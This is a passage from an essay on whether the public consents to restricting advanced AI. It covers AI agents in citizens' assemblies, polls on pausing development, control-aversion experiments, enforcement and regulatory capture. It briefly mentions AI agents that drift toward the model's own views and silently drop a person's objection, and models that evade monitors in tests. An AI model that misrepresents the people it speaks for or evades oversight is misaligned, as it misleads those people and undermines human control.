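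Anthis and colleagues suggest using agents where a decision depends on private information that companies or governments can't readily share. This could help with secrecy in a citizens' assembly, since an agent could read a classified incident report on behalf of a farmer who isn't allowed to see it. But the farmer couldn't check whether the agent had understood the report as he would have, and he would have to trust whoever built the agent. He would have very little reason to trust the builder if it were the company under review.

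Agents may also make people sound more alike than they are. Landemore cites *The Economist*'s finding that leading models tend to express a narrower range of moral views than people around the world hold. Anthis and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings as a debate went on. A devout villager's agent might start by defending her view and end up closer to the model's. Readers of the final text would see a consensus and have no way of knowing that her agent had dropped her objection. Participants in the human discussions that Landemore plans might notice some of these changes.

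### Who would join a discussion run by AI?

Some people would not take part in a discussion if AI helped run it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks for running an online discussion, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. Each person saw six tasks, three randomly attributed to humans and three to AI. When humans did the work, 47% were willing to take part, compared with 40% when AI did it. The share who expected a good discussion fell from 57% to 48%.

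Among people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason. The drop in interest was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI, and it shrank or disappeared among those who saw great benefits. This is a serious problem for consultations about AI in particular, because an AI-run discussion of a superintelligence ban would tend to lose the people most likely to support the ban, and the usual quotas wouldn't correct for their absence. Anthropic's interviews probably had this bias at two stages, because they reached only Claude users, and only those willing to be interviewed by Claude.

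The German respondents read about AI facilitation but didn't try it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that experience might make people more favourable, and they cite another study in which participants often preferred AI-written group statements to those of human mediators. But those participants had already agreed to take part. Most people who receive an invitation will know only what the German respondents knew. Organisers could offer a choice between a human and an AI facilitator, which would cost more but might keep sceptics from opting out.

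### Approval without power

This leaves companies open to the charge that they collect the public's approval without giving up any power. A company can announce that it has listened to 80,000 people, and a legislator may conclude that the public has had its say. The researchers who ran the 2023 experiment published their data and code and listed their own mistakes, which is more than most government consultations do. But even a sincere consultation can make the company's authority seem more legitimate than it is.

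The companies' defenders can fairly say that the public's constitution produced a less biased model, that OpenAI changed its rules after hearing disagreement, and that governments can now use a tested way of finding statements that opposing groups both accept. Not every product decision needs a binding vote. Hardly anyone would want one on how a chatbot should answer questions about the moon landing, and a company that asks its users about such things will probably make a better product.

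That defence works only where people who dislike the result can opt out, as they can with a chatbot but not with a superintelligence. A company that wanted to share power could promise before a consultation to adopt every principle that passes a threshold set by an outside body, and let that body publish any refusals. It could also agree to train a more capable model only if that decision passed the same threshold. The first promise would reduce the company's control over its product, while the second could prevent it from making the product at all. So far, the companies' consultations have not addressed whether to train more capable models.

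## Do people want advanced AI restricted, and whom would they trust to do it?

Most people surveyed in 2025 and 2026 want AI companies to go more slowly and face binding safety rules. They agree much less about whether to stop the development of more capable systems, and about who should have the power to stop it. Unlike the companies' consultations, some of these surveys asked whether anyone should build such systems at all. Their results need careful reading, because support for the same ban in one American survey was 63% or 21%, depending on the other options offered.

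### Stop, slow down or carry on?

Shortly before launching its statement, the Future of Life Institute commissioned the survey that comes closest to asking about superintelligence. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

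The 64% combines the 30% who chose "never" in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) with the roughly 34% who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe. The second group asked for proof of safety, not a public vote. Respondents had just read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, so their answers reflect what people think after a short, rather alarming briefing that most Americans hadn't had.

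When respondents rated several policies separately, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, although the two policies differ. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some of them must have backed both. Ratings like these show how attractive each policy sounds by itself, but not which one people would choose.

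Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Amodei had called for a slowdown. It asked them to choose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks, because AI is good enough already, and continuing it for the sake of significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and 30% to 40% in each country favoured continuing, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Only Britain exceeded 50%, by less than the margin of error, although Digi24 calls the overall result a majority for a pause.

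The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported that 48% of Americans surveyed wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted to continue it and 22% didn't know. About 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 15% saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause.

Support for stopping is lower when people can choose to slow down instead. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave Americans four options. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% wanted them to keep the present pace and 5% wanted them to speed up, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The two polls differ in other ways, but many people who choose a pause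 over carrying on would probably accept a milder measure.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September, using a panel recruited by random sampling, which is usually more representative than a panel of web volunteers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow. The share who thought it was too quick was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The 22-point gap is sizeable, but political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, considers the lack of partisan polarization on AI striking when the parties are so far apart on almost everything else.

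### How the alternatives change support for a ban

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters from volunteer web panels on 10–11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), describes how voters chose between a ban and different alternatives.

| Ban on offer | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
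| AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI safety rules | 38% | 47% |

These answers are consistent because most voters rank mandatory standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. In a referendum, voters would pass a ban if the alternative were no regulation, but reject it by about three to one if the alternative were mandatory standards.

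Voters also answered differently when they had no alternative to choose. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The ban in the table was also temporary, lasting only until research proved the more powerful systems safe. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48% agreed that companies should wait but preferred standards to the ban. They may have seen a difference between "smarter than humans" and "more powerful than today's". But people also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody mentions an objection.

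Support for oversight in general holds up much better. The institute asked about it in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national-security tests of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. The 78% probably overstates support, because the standards were meant to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Even for the national-security tests, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one.

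Sponsors tend to find support for what they already favour. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition, emphasised the 64% who would forbid superhuman AI for now or forever. The AI Policy Institute emphasised that respondents preferred standards to a ban. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Voters in both parties agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, "not billionaires in Silicon Valley". Few people would choose billionaires when the question is worded this way, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would want to decide. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

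These sponsors could have slanted their results through their choice of question and headline, without falsifying anything. The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls are a better check because neither pollster campaigns for an AI policy. Both polls found that most Americans wanted more caution.

### China, jobs and other costs

Most Americans choose caution on AI even when pollsters mention that restrictions could let China win, an argument supporters of fast development often make. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United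 States might lose its lead.

People also want their country to compete in AI, though they mostly choose safety when pollsters make them choose. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation, but 69% also said it was important to keep competing with China. Gallup found in 2025 that 79% wanted their country to have more advanced AI than others, while large majorities in both parties wanted to keep safety rules.

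People respond differently when asked which danger is greater. In a 2024 poll sponsored by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, a plurality thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. The group concluded that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions, though even then only a minority wanted rapid development. In Politico's poll, nearly half of 2024 Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

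Jobs also affect support. A survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States asked whether an independent authority should monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text and images. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain, according to Social Europe. The article dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and 2024–2025 in another, both well before the alarm of autumn 2026.

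Respondents also said how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers, under three scenarios. Support for strict regulation was highest when firms cut jobs without making more money. It was lower when the cuts raised profits, and lowest when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario mattered at least as much as ideology. If people believed a promise of new jobs, some who now favour strict rules could accept looser ones.

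Most of these questions include only a vague drawback, if any. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". But someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast would see a slowdown as a benefit. A harder question would be whether to accept a ten-year wait for a cancer drug. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, so some supporters of a pause might change their minds if they thought it would deprive them of a cure.

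### What people choose in a conjoint experiment

A conjoint experiment shows how people weigh several features of a policy at once. Researchers randomly assign features to two policy packages, ask respondents to choose between them, and compare how often packages with each feature are chosen. Because of the random assignment, a package that promises safety is no more likely than any other to include, say, government control. If respondents choose packages that promise safety more often, researchers can attribute the difference to that promise.

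Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Each proposal had three features:

- It would strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
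- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

One pair might set a national safety rule written by a government against an international innovation rule written by technology firms. A single choice between them doesn't show which feature mattered, but more than 128,000 choices do. The researchers calculated a marginal mean for each feature, which is the share of proposals with that feature that people chose:

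$$\text{MM}(\text{safety}) = E[\text{chosen} \mid \text{objective} = \text{safety}]$$

Safety had by far the largest effect, a 12-percentage-point advantage over innovation. Exactly half of all proposals win, so people chose about 56% of safety proposals and 44% of innovation proposals. These figures slightly understate the preference because about 43 of every 100 safety proposals faced another safety proposal and won half the time on average. The other 57 must have won about 34 or 35 times to bring the total to 56, so safety beat innovation about 60% to 40% when the two met.

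That is still much milder than Quinnipiac's 81%. Innovation may sound less dangerous when described as the aim of a regulation than when described as a race against other countries. Careless answers also pull results towards 50%, and about 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large. People slightly preferred governments to technology firms, and international rules to national ones. The preference for governments was also inconsistent. It averaged only about three points, but compared with the first topic a person saw, it was four points stronger in the second and three points stronger in the third, so it was probably close to zero in the first.

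Preferences also varied by country. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. Respondents in every country favored safety, although the result in China wasn't statistically significant.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who distrust their government support AI regulation about as much as people who trust it. Even the less popular features of the proposals in their experiment got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone wants superintelligence banned, because every proposal regulated existing kinds of AI without prohibiting anything.

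### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

The Future of Life Institute's survey also asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and AI companies. Respondents who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first. When Bryson Gillette asked whose guidance on AI safety people trusted, one in five trusted nobody. The share was about one in four among those who knew most, so ignorance alone doesn't explain this distrust.

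Public trust in governments to regulate AI is mixed. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed adults in 25 countries in early 2025, including 28,333 outside the United States. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reported that in the median country, 55% had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI. In the United States, 44% did and 47% didn't. By September 2026, according to Labow, 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

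People trust companies less. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, close to what Anthropic had found in its own survey. Yet *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which more than half of voters gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for safeguards, about as many as gave it to the federal government. The two findings are compatible, since people can hold companies responsible for safeguards without trusting them to decide what standard those safeguards should meet.

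### What did RAND's respondents mean by "none of the above"?

RAND, an American research organisation, also found strong support for oversight and no agreement about who should provide it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 78% gave a 6 or higher and 48% gave a 10. The word "responsible" makes the idea hard to oppose, and a 6 is only lukewarm, so the 48% is better evidence of strong support than the 78%.

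Respondents then said whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". The other options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and "no oversight necessary".

Sargent and colleagues treat choosing "none of the above" as having no opinion, and some of their results support this. People who thought American leadership in AI more important were more likely to choose any of the other answers, even a foreign government, over "none". One would expect this if "none" attracted people who hadn't thought much about AI. Respondents from households earning more than $50,000 were also more likely to choose one of the partnerships over "none".

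But people who distrusted every option could also choose "none of the above", and the list had no separate "don't know" for people without an opinion. Each extra point respondents gave to the importance of monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none" by about 23% and the US government by about 12%, but lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. More concerned people were thus readier to name a government or a group of countries but warier of companies, which is consistent with "none" meaning either distrust or no opinion. Many Americans told other pollsters outright that they trusted nobody on AI safety, or neither party, so it would be a mistake to assume that RAND's respondents had no opinion.

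The words "manage and operate" also fail to separate running AI from regulating it. Airlines operate planes, for example, while a government agency regulates the airlines. Someone who wanted the same arrangement for AI would have had no good answer, because "private firms" would sound like a vote against oversight and "the US government" would put officials in charge of running the models. Someone who thought nobody should operate such systems would also have had to choose "none".

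Sargent and colleagues chose this wording because they thought people would find it less abstract than a question about governance, and because some proposals would let only approved operators run the most capable models. Among people who picked one of the named arrangements, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership. These answers show support for a jointly run laboratory. Sargent and colleagues conclude from them that many Americans trust international bodies to oversee AI, but running a laboratory is different from policing other people's laboratories. Lundgren and Tallberg asked more directly about regulation and found that Americans had no clear preference for international rules.

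### Why support in a survey is not consent

The surveys provide good evidence that most people in the countries polled want AI regulated, and that most Americans want its development slowed. Support is strongest for compulsory safety standards. Many people also support a ban, but far fewer do when they can choose strict standards instead.

Simmons defines consent as giving someone a special right to act. A respondent who rates oversight 10 out of 10 and then picks "none of the above" has asked for a restriction without giving anyone the right to impose it. Even if she names an enforcer, she is only giving an opinion, and she can't consent for anyone else.

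The poll questions are also too vague to show support for a particular law. Someone among Quinnipiac's 86% might want independent safety standards but object to the life sentences in the British bill. A voter who ranks AI last of 13 issues may want it restricted but never vote on that basis, so legislators are fairly free to ignore her.

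## Why do people suspect restrictions imposed from above?

People who want AI restricted can still be suspicious of anyone who offers to do it. Some of this suspicion is a dislike of being controlled, which a person can feel even about a rule she would have followed anyway. The rest is reasoned objection to the controller, who might spy on people, favour friends or refuse to give up power. Public arguments about AI often treat the two as one, but they need different remedies. A government can sometimes ease the dislike by showing that a rule works, or by offering a good alternative to what it forbids. Neither will satisfy someone who expects the government to abuse its powers, because she wants it to have fewer of them.

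### Reactance and the hidden costs of control

Reactance is the motivation to resist a rule because it seems to take away a freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm, who introduced the idea in 1966, thought that people react only if they believed they had the freedom, and react more strongly the more they value it. A ban on parking outside their own homes can therefore infuriate people who assumed they were free to park there.

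In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) had pairs of people play a game for money. An agent received 120 units and decided how many to give to a principal, to whom each unit was worth twice as much. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a low minimum or leave the agent free. *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2014) reports that free agents gave 23 units on average, while agents held to a minimum of 10 gave only 17.5. The minimum lowered the average even though it should help against a selfish agent, who would otherwise give nothing. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

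Several later experimenters did not find that control made principals worse off on average, though they generally found some agents who gave less when controlled. Kessler and Leider suspected that how a minimum is set matters. They tested this with 464 students and a minimum of just 4 units. In one version, a player could impose the minimum only on the other player. In another, one player chose whether to impose it before either knew who would be the agent, so he might be binding himself. In a third, both players had to agree to the minimum, again before they knew their roles. The table shows average gifts among pairs who had made a non-binding agreement that the agent would give 40.

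| How the minimum came about | Gift if the other player didn't want it | Gift if the other player wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| One player imposed it on the other | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| One player imposed it on whoever became the agent | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Both players had to agree | 19.8 | 22.2 |

Control clearly backfired only when one side imposed it on the other. The drop in the second row could easily be chance, and where both sides had to agree, requesting the minimum raised gifts slightly. But consent didn't make people generous. The 22.2 units in the last row are fewer than agents gave under an imposed minimum, but the comparison is rough because the players chose whether to make the agreement. Among pairs without an agreement, requesting the minimum tended to raise gifts in every version.

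### Compulsory apps, vaccines and thermostats

The games involve small sums and strangers. *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2020) looked for the same reaction to real policies. In April and May 2020, 4,799 Germans answered an online survey about a contact-tracing app, vaccination, masks, and limits on travel and social contact. They rated how much they would agree to each measure if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and how much they would agree if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance.

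The share of people who agreed to the app fell from 51% if it was voluntary to 29% if it was compulsory, and the share who didn't agree at all rose from 22% to 41%. For masks and travel limits, compulsion made no difference on average. Depending on the measure, 25% to 40% of people agreed less under compulsion, 12% to 28% agreed more, and about half gave the same answer both times.

People who distrusted the government were more averse to compulsion on all five measures. People who trusted strangers more were also more averse, perhaps because they took enforcement as an insult to citizens who would have cooperated anyway. Older East Germans, who had grown up under a coercive state, were less averse than older West Germans to compulsion on every measure except masks.

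Because these answers are linked with distrust, they don't isolate a purely emotional dislike. Schmelz would count someone as control-averse even if she rated a compulsory app lower for a reason, such as not wanting the government to have her location data.

Opposition to compulsory vaccination also lasted longer than opposition to vaccination itself. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) reports three surveys of the same 2,018 Germans, ending in May 2021. Only 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination every time, but 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination every time. Three-quarters of those who always opposed compulsion had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey. People who trusted public institutions more were more likely to move from opposition to willingness, though the surveys can't show that trust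 caused the change.

Rules about home life provoked even more aversion. Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, asked 3,306 Germans about climate measures, such as keeping the living room no warmer than 21°C. If that limit was voluntary, 63% agreed to it, compared with 25% if it was compulsory. The best predictor of aversion was the feeling that a compulsory rule "restricts my freedom". People who thought a measure was effective usually minded compulsion less, but not when it concerned their heating or their meat. Telling respondents that enforcement would stop free riders, or that cutting emissions was a shared moral duty, had almost no effect.

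### How much of this applies to AI developers?

These surveys concern rules on people's own homes and bodies, while most proposals for frontier AI would bind a few companies. Few people believe they are free to train a frontier model, so by Brehm's reasoning they shouldn't much mind a rule against it. Of the five climate measures, Germans felt least restricted by limits on short-haul flights. Schmelz and Bowles suggest this may be because Germans have decent trains. People who could keep using today's chatbots under a superintelligence ban would also have a decent alternative.

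The surveys also didn't measure support for the policies. A driver might hate giving up her car and still vote to ban cars from the city centre. The German results therefore can't predict how the public would vote on AI, and they don't contradict the broad support for binding safety rules. Reactance would become more likely if a government took something away from users directly, for example by requiring identity checks before anyone could use a chatbot or by withdrawing a model that people relied on at work.

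The experiments suggest that a legal minimum could reduce some developers' safety efforts and increase others'. If a law required 20 safety tests on each new model, a company that had been running 50 out of conscience might drop to 20, as some agents in the experiments dropped to the minimum, while a company that had been running five would have to run four times as many. Regulators also depend on behavior they can't easily check, such as engineers promptly reporting worrying results, and resentful engineers might be slower to do so. But the players in these experiments had only a few dollars at stake and no competitors, so a company with billions invested can't be expected to behave in quite the same way.

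If Kessler and Leider's results carry over, developers would resent a rule less when it also bound the government's own AI projects and when they had agreed to it beforehand. But asking for the developers' agreement would strengthen many people's fear that the companies will write the rules.

Bowles suggested prices as another way to avoid resentment, telling Mother Jones (2026) that "people don't feel like they are being controlled by a higher price". A tax on very large training runs might annoy developers less than a ban, but the richest companies would pay it and carry on. Taxes are therefore better suited to reducing pollution than to preventing an accident that must not happen even once. Bowles and Schmelz accept that compulsion sometimes works, and they cite seat belts and smoking restrictions as successes.

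### Would a ban need mass surveillance?

OpenAI's founders and Bloomington's Mayor Thomson warned that a ban could require surveillance. They fear that inspectors couldn't tell a forbidden project from an ordinary one without looking at what people do on their computers.

The best reply to people who worry about inspections of their laptops is that frontier AI takes an enormous amount of equipment. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion compares the industrial process behind advanced AI to the one behind nuclear weapons, which is largely traceable. Suppose a law covers training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and a good AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. One chip would need almost 800 years for such a run, while 10,000 chips would need about a month. That many chips are very expensive and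 use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could look for them without inspecting anyone's laptop.

A reader of the magazine objected that superintelligence may depend more on finding the right algorithm than on scale, in which case nobody could detect a project from outside the building. The reader offered no evidence, but the worry is reasonable. If better methods halved the necessary computing every year, after ten years about ten chips could do in a month what now takes 10,000 chips. Inspectors would then have to search ordinary offices, or governments would have to restrict research itself, as the British draft already does for research by AI systems.

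A narrow law therefore answers the objection for now. It could limit routine inspections to large data centres, require a court warrant for any other search and make the government publish how many searches it carries out. If the necessary equipment shrinks, enforcing the ban will require routine inspections of smaller sites, which the law would not allow. A sunset clause would at least force legislators to decide openly whether to extend the searches.

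### Would the leading companies write the rules?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that established companies would use safety rules to shut out competitors. He borrowed an old analogy to Prohibition in the United States, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from. In his version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists and the big AI companies are the bootleggers. Both Andreessen and the companies he accuses have money at stake.

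Distrust of the companies extends beyond investors who want less regulation. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who writes on AI governance, rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone but warns against "handing companies control without accountability". In *Thinking in Public*, under the heading "Pacing is not direction", she also responded to a statement in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including chief executives, asked the American government to support an international effort to pace development.

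Whether a rule helps the leading companies depends on the kind of rule. A licence that required $20 million of testing a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $20 billion and half the revenue of a start-up earning $40 million. Exempting small developers, as OpenAI's founders suggested, would remove much of that advantage. A ban on superintelligence would hurt the leaders most, since they are closest to building it and have invested the most. They might still benefit a little, because they could keep selling today's models while the law stopped anyone from overtaking them with something far better.

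Open records are the most useful safeguard here. A government could publish each draft of a rule, a record of every meeting with a company and the source of each capability threshold. It could also hire its own technical staff, so that it didn't have to rely on the companies' claims about what is feasible. Publication gives start-ups, journalists and courts evidence they can use, though it doesn't prevent regulatory capture.

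### Would a ban freeze out poorer countries?

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. China had a stake in this, since it has strong AI companies and had been struggling with American limits on chip exports. But countries with much less AI have grounds for the same complaint. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to become India's foreign minister, used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" for a system that let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred all others from having them.

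People could easily make that comparison with Miotti's plan, in which a coalition would use its control over advanced chips to stop outsiders. A hospital in Nairobi might find it harder to buy chips for reading X-rays because governments elsewhere were worried about superintelligence.

Supporters of a ban can answer that a ban with no exceptions would differ from the nuclear arrangement. The United States and China would have to stop first, because they have the most advanced projects, while a country with no frontier company would give up little in the near term. Poorer countries might also do worse without a ban, because whoever built superintelligence first could stop everyone else from building it and then decide whether and on what terms to share the benefits.

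That answer works only if the ban is narrow and binds the countries that wrote it. The law would have to guarantee access to chips for ordinary uses, give countries outside the original coalition a vote on how to apply it, and cover the coalition's own armed forces. If the law exempted American or Chinese military projects, Singh's complaint would apply in full.

### Should inventors have to ask first?

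Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should let people try new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise. Nobody can prove that something untried is safe. People also blame officials for approving a harmful product but rarely for blocking a useful one, because those it would have helped may never learn what they missed. Even honest officials will therefore tend to block too much.

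This argument is good when people can correct a mistake afterwards, but much weaker when a mistake could kill everyone. Thierer himself allows exceptions when someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as compelling.

The physicist Michael Nielsen explains why that standard is hard to meet. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he points out that if people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, and that people who could describe one have good reason not to publish it. Critics who demand a detailed scenario may therefore be asking for something nobody can safely provide, even if the danger is real. But if legislators stopped asking for evidence altogether, anyone could get a technology banned by claiming that its dangers were too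 sophisticated to describe. Legislators could reasonably look for evidence in existing systems, for example by asking how often models evade their monitors in tests.

A narrow ban with a sunset clause answers most of Thierer's concern, because it leaves other inventors free and expires unless renewed. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks requiring prior permission is always wrong, but that person would also have to oppose licences for nuclear reactors.

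### Who would control the controller?

Ball worries that a worldwide ban would concentrate too much power. A reader commenting in Persuasion explained the reasoning behind this kind of worry. Somebody has to decide what counts as superintelligence, who is breaking the rule and how to enforce it, so trying to keep anyone from having ultimate power tends to create an ultimate authority somewhere else.

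Defenders of a ban can reply that forbidding one activity is a much smaller power than ruling the world, and that governments can divide that power among several bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites and reports violations to the UN Security Council, but has no army. An AI agency could inspect data centres while a separate council decided what to do about violations, national governments carried out the decisions, and a court heard appeals. Open records would let outsiders check whether the agency treated everyone alike.

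Dividing the power makes abuse harder, but it also makes enforcement harder. Suppose five countries run the council and any action needs four votes. Two countries with secret projects could protect each other, and any four could cripple the fifth's legitimate AI industry. If action needed all five votes, no country could be outvoted, but a cheating country could block action against itself. Requiring only three votes would make it harder for cheats to protect each other but easier for a majority to bully the rest. The court has the same problem because judges with the power to stop abusive raids might also mistakenly stop necessary ones.

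No design fully answers this objection. Expiry dates, courts and open records can lower the risk of abuse, but an agency strong enough to stop every superintelligence project would be dangerous if the wrong people took it over.

Fear of concentrated power is also a reason to restrict superintelligence. Nielsen argues that the fundamental issue is how much power a superintelligence would give its user or itself. Even a perfectly obedient one could do terrible damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. He also worries that the technology would put catastrophic weapons within reach of small groups, so spreading it widely wouldn't necessarily help. A government that leaves developers alone may therefore allow a far more dangerous concentration of power than the agency Ball objects to, with no court to hear appeals against it.

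People who share this fear can still reasonably disagree about a ban, because they disagree about whether superintelligence is possible, how soon it could arrive, and what it would do. If it is impossible or a century away, a worldwide agency to prevent it would be dangerous and have very little justification. If it is close and would give its first owner a decisive advantage, the agency is the smaller danger, at least while legislators can still abolish it.

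## How far does suspicion decide which AI rules can pass?

Public fear of a powerful regulator has blocked few AI rules so far. Between 2024 and 2026, companies, trade associations and elected officials stopped or weakened several rules, including some that most voters supported in polls. They mostly cited cost, poor design and conflicting state laws. This evidence is mostly American, though, and mostly concerns reporting, testing and audits, which are far milder than a ban on superintelligence.

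### Why a popular rule can fail

Voters may support a rule without caring much about it. A legislator who blocks it then loses few votes, because its supporters vote on other issues, such as prices or immigration. If rules fail because voters give them low priority, they should start to pass once voters become alarmed about AI, even if companies still object.

Organised opponents may also have more influence than a larger but scattered public, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $40 million each and be worth $2 to each of 200 million adults. The public would gain $400 million and the companies would lose $200 million. But hardly anyone would spend an afternoon lobbying for $2, while each company could sensibly spend millions to stop the rule. If lobbying is the obstacle, we would expect bills to be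 narrowed when companies object and to pass more easily when companies support them.

Or people may want AI restricted but distrust whoever would enforce the restrictions. If so, we would expect support to drop when a pollster describes the enforcer, opponents to campaign on fear of that enforcer, and voters to punish politicians who write such rules.

The low priority voters give AI rules and lobbying against those rules reinforce each other, since lobbyists have the most influence when few voters are paying attention. Suspicion of imposed rules would be the main obstacle only if AI rules were failing because people distrust the enforcer.

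### California's 2024 veto

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made companies run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have allowed the attorney general to sue developers and created a state board to oversee those models. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the tech industry lobbied hard against the bill. The American Prospect describes an "all-out campaign" by Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. The trade group Chamber of Progress complained of "science fiction fantasies" in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. KQED reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

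Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power rather than how people used them. It could therefore miss a dangerous small model while burdening harmless uses of a large one. He didn't say that Californians feared the new board, and he accepted that California might have to act alone.

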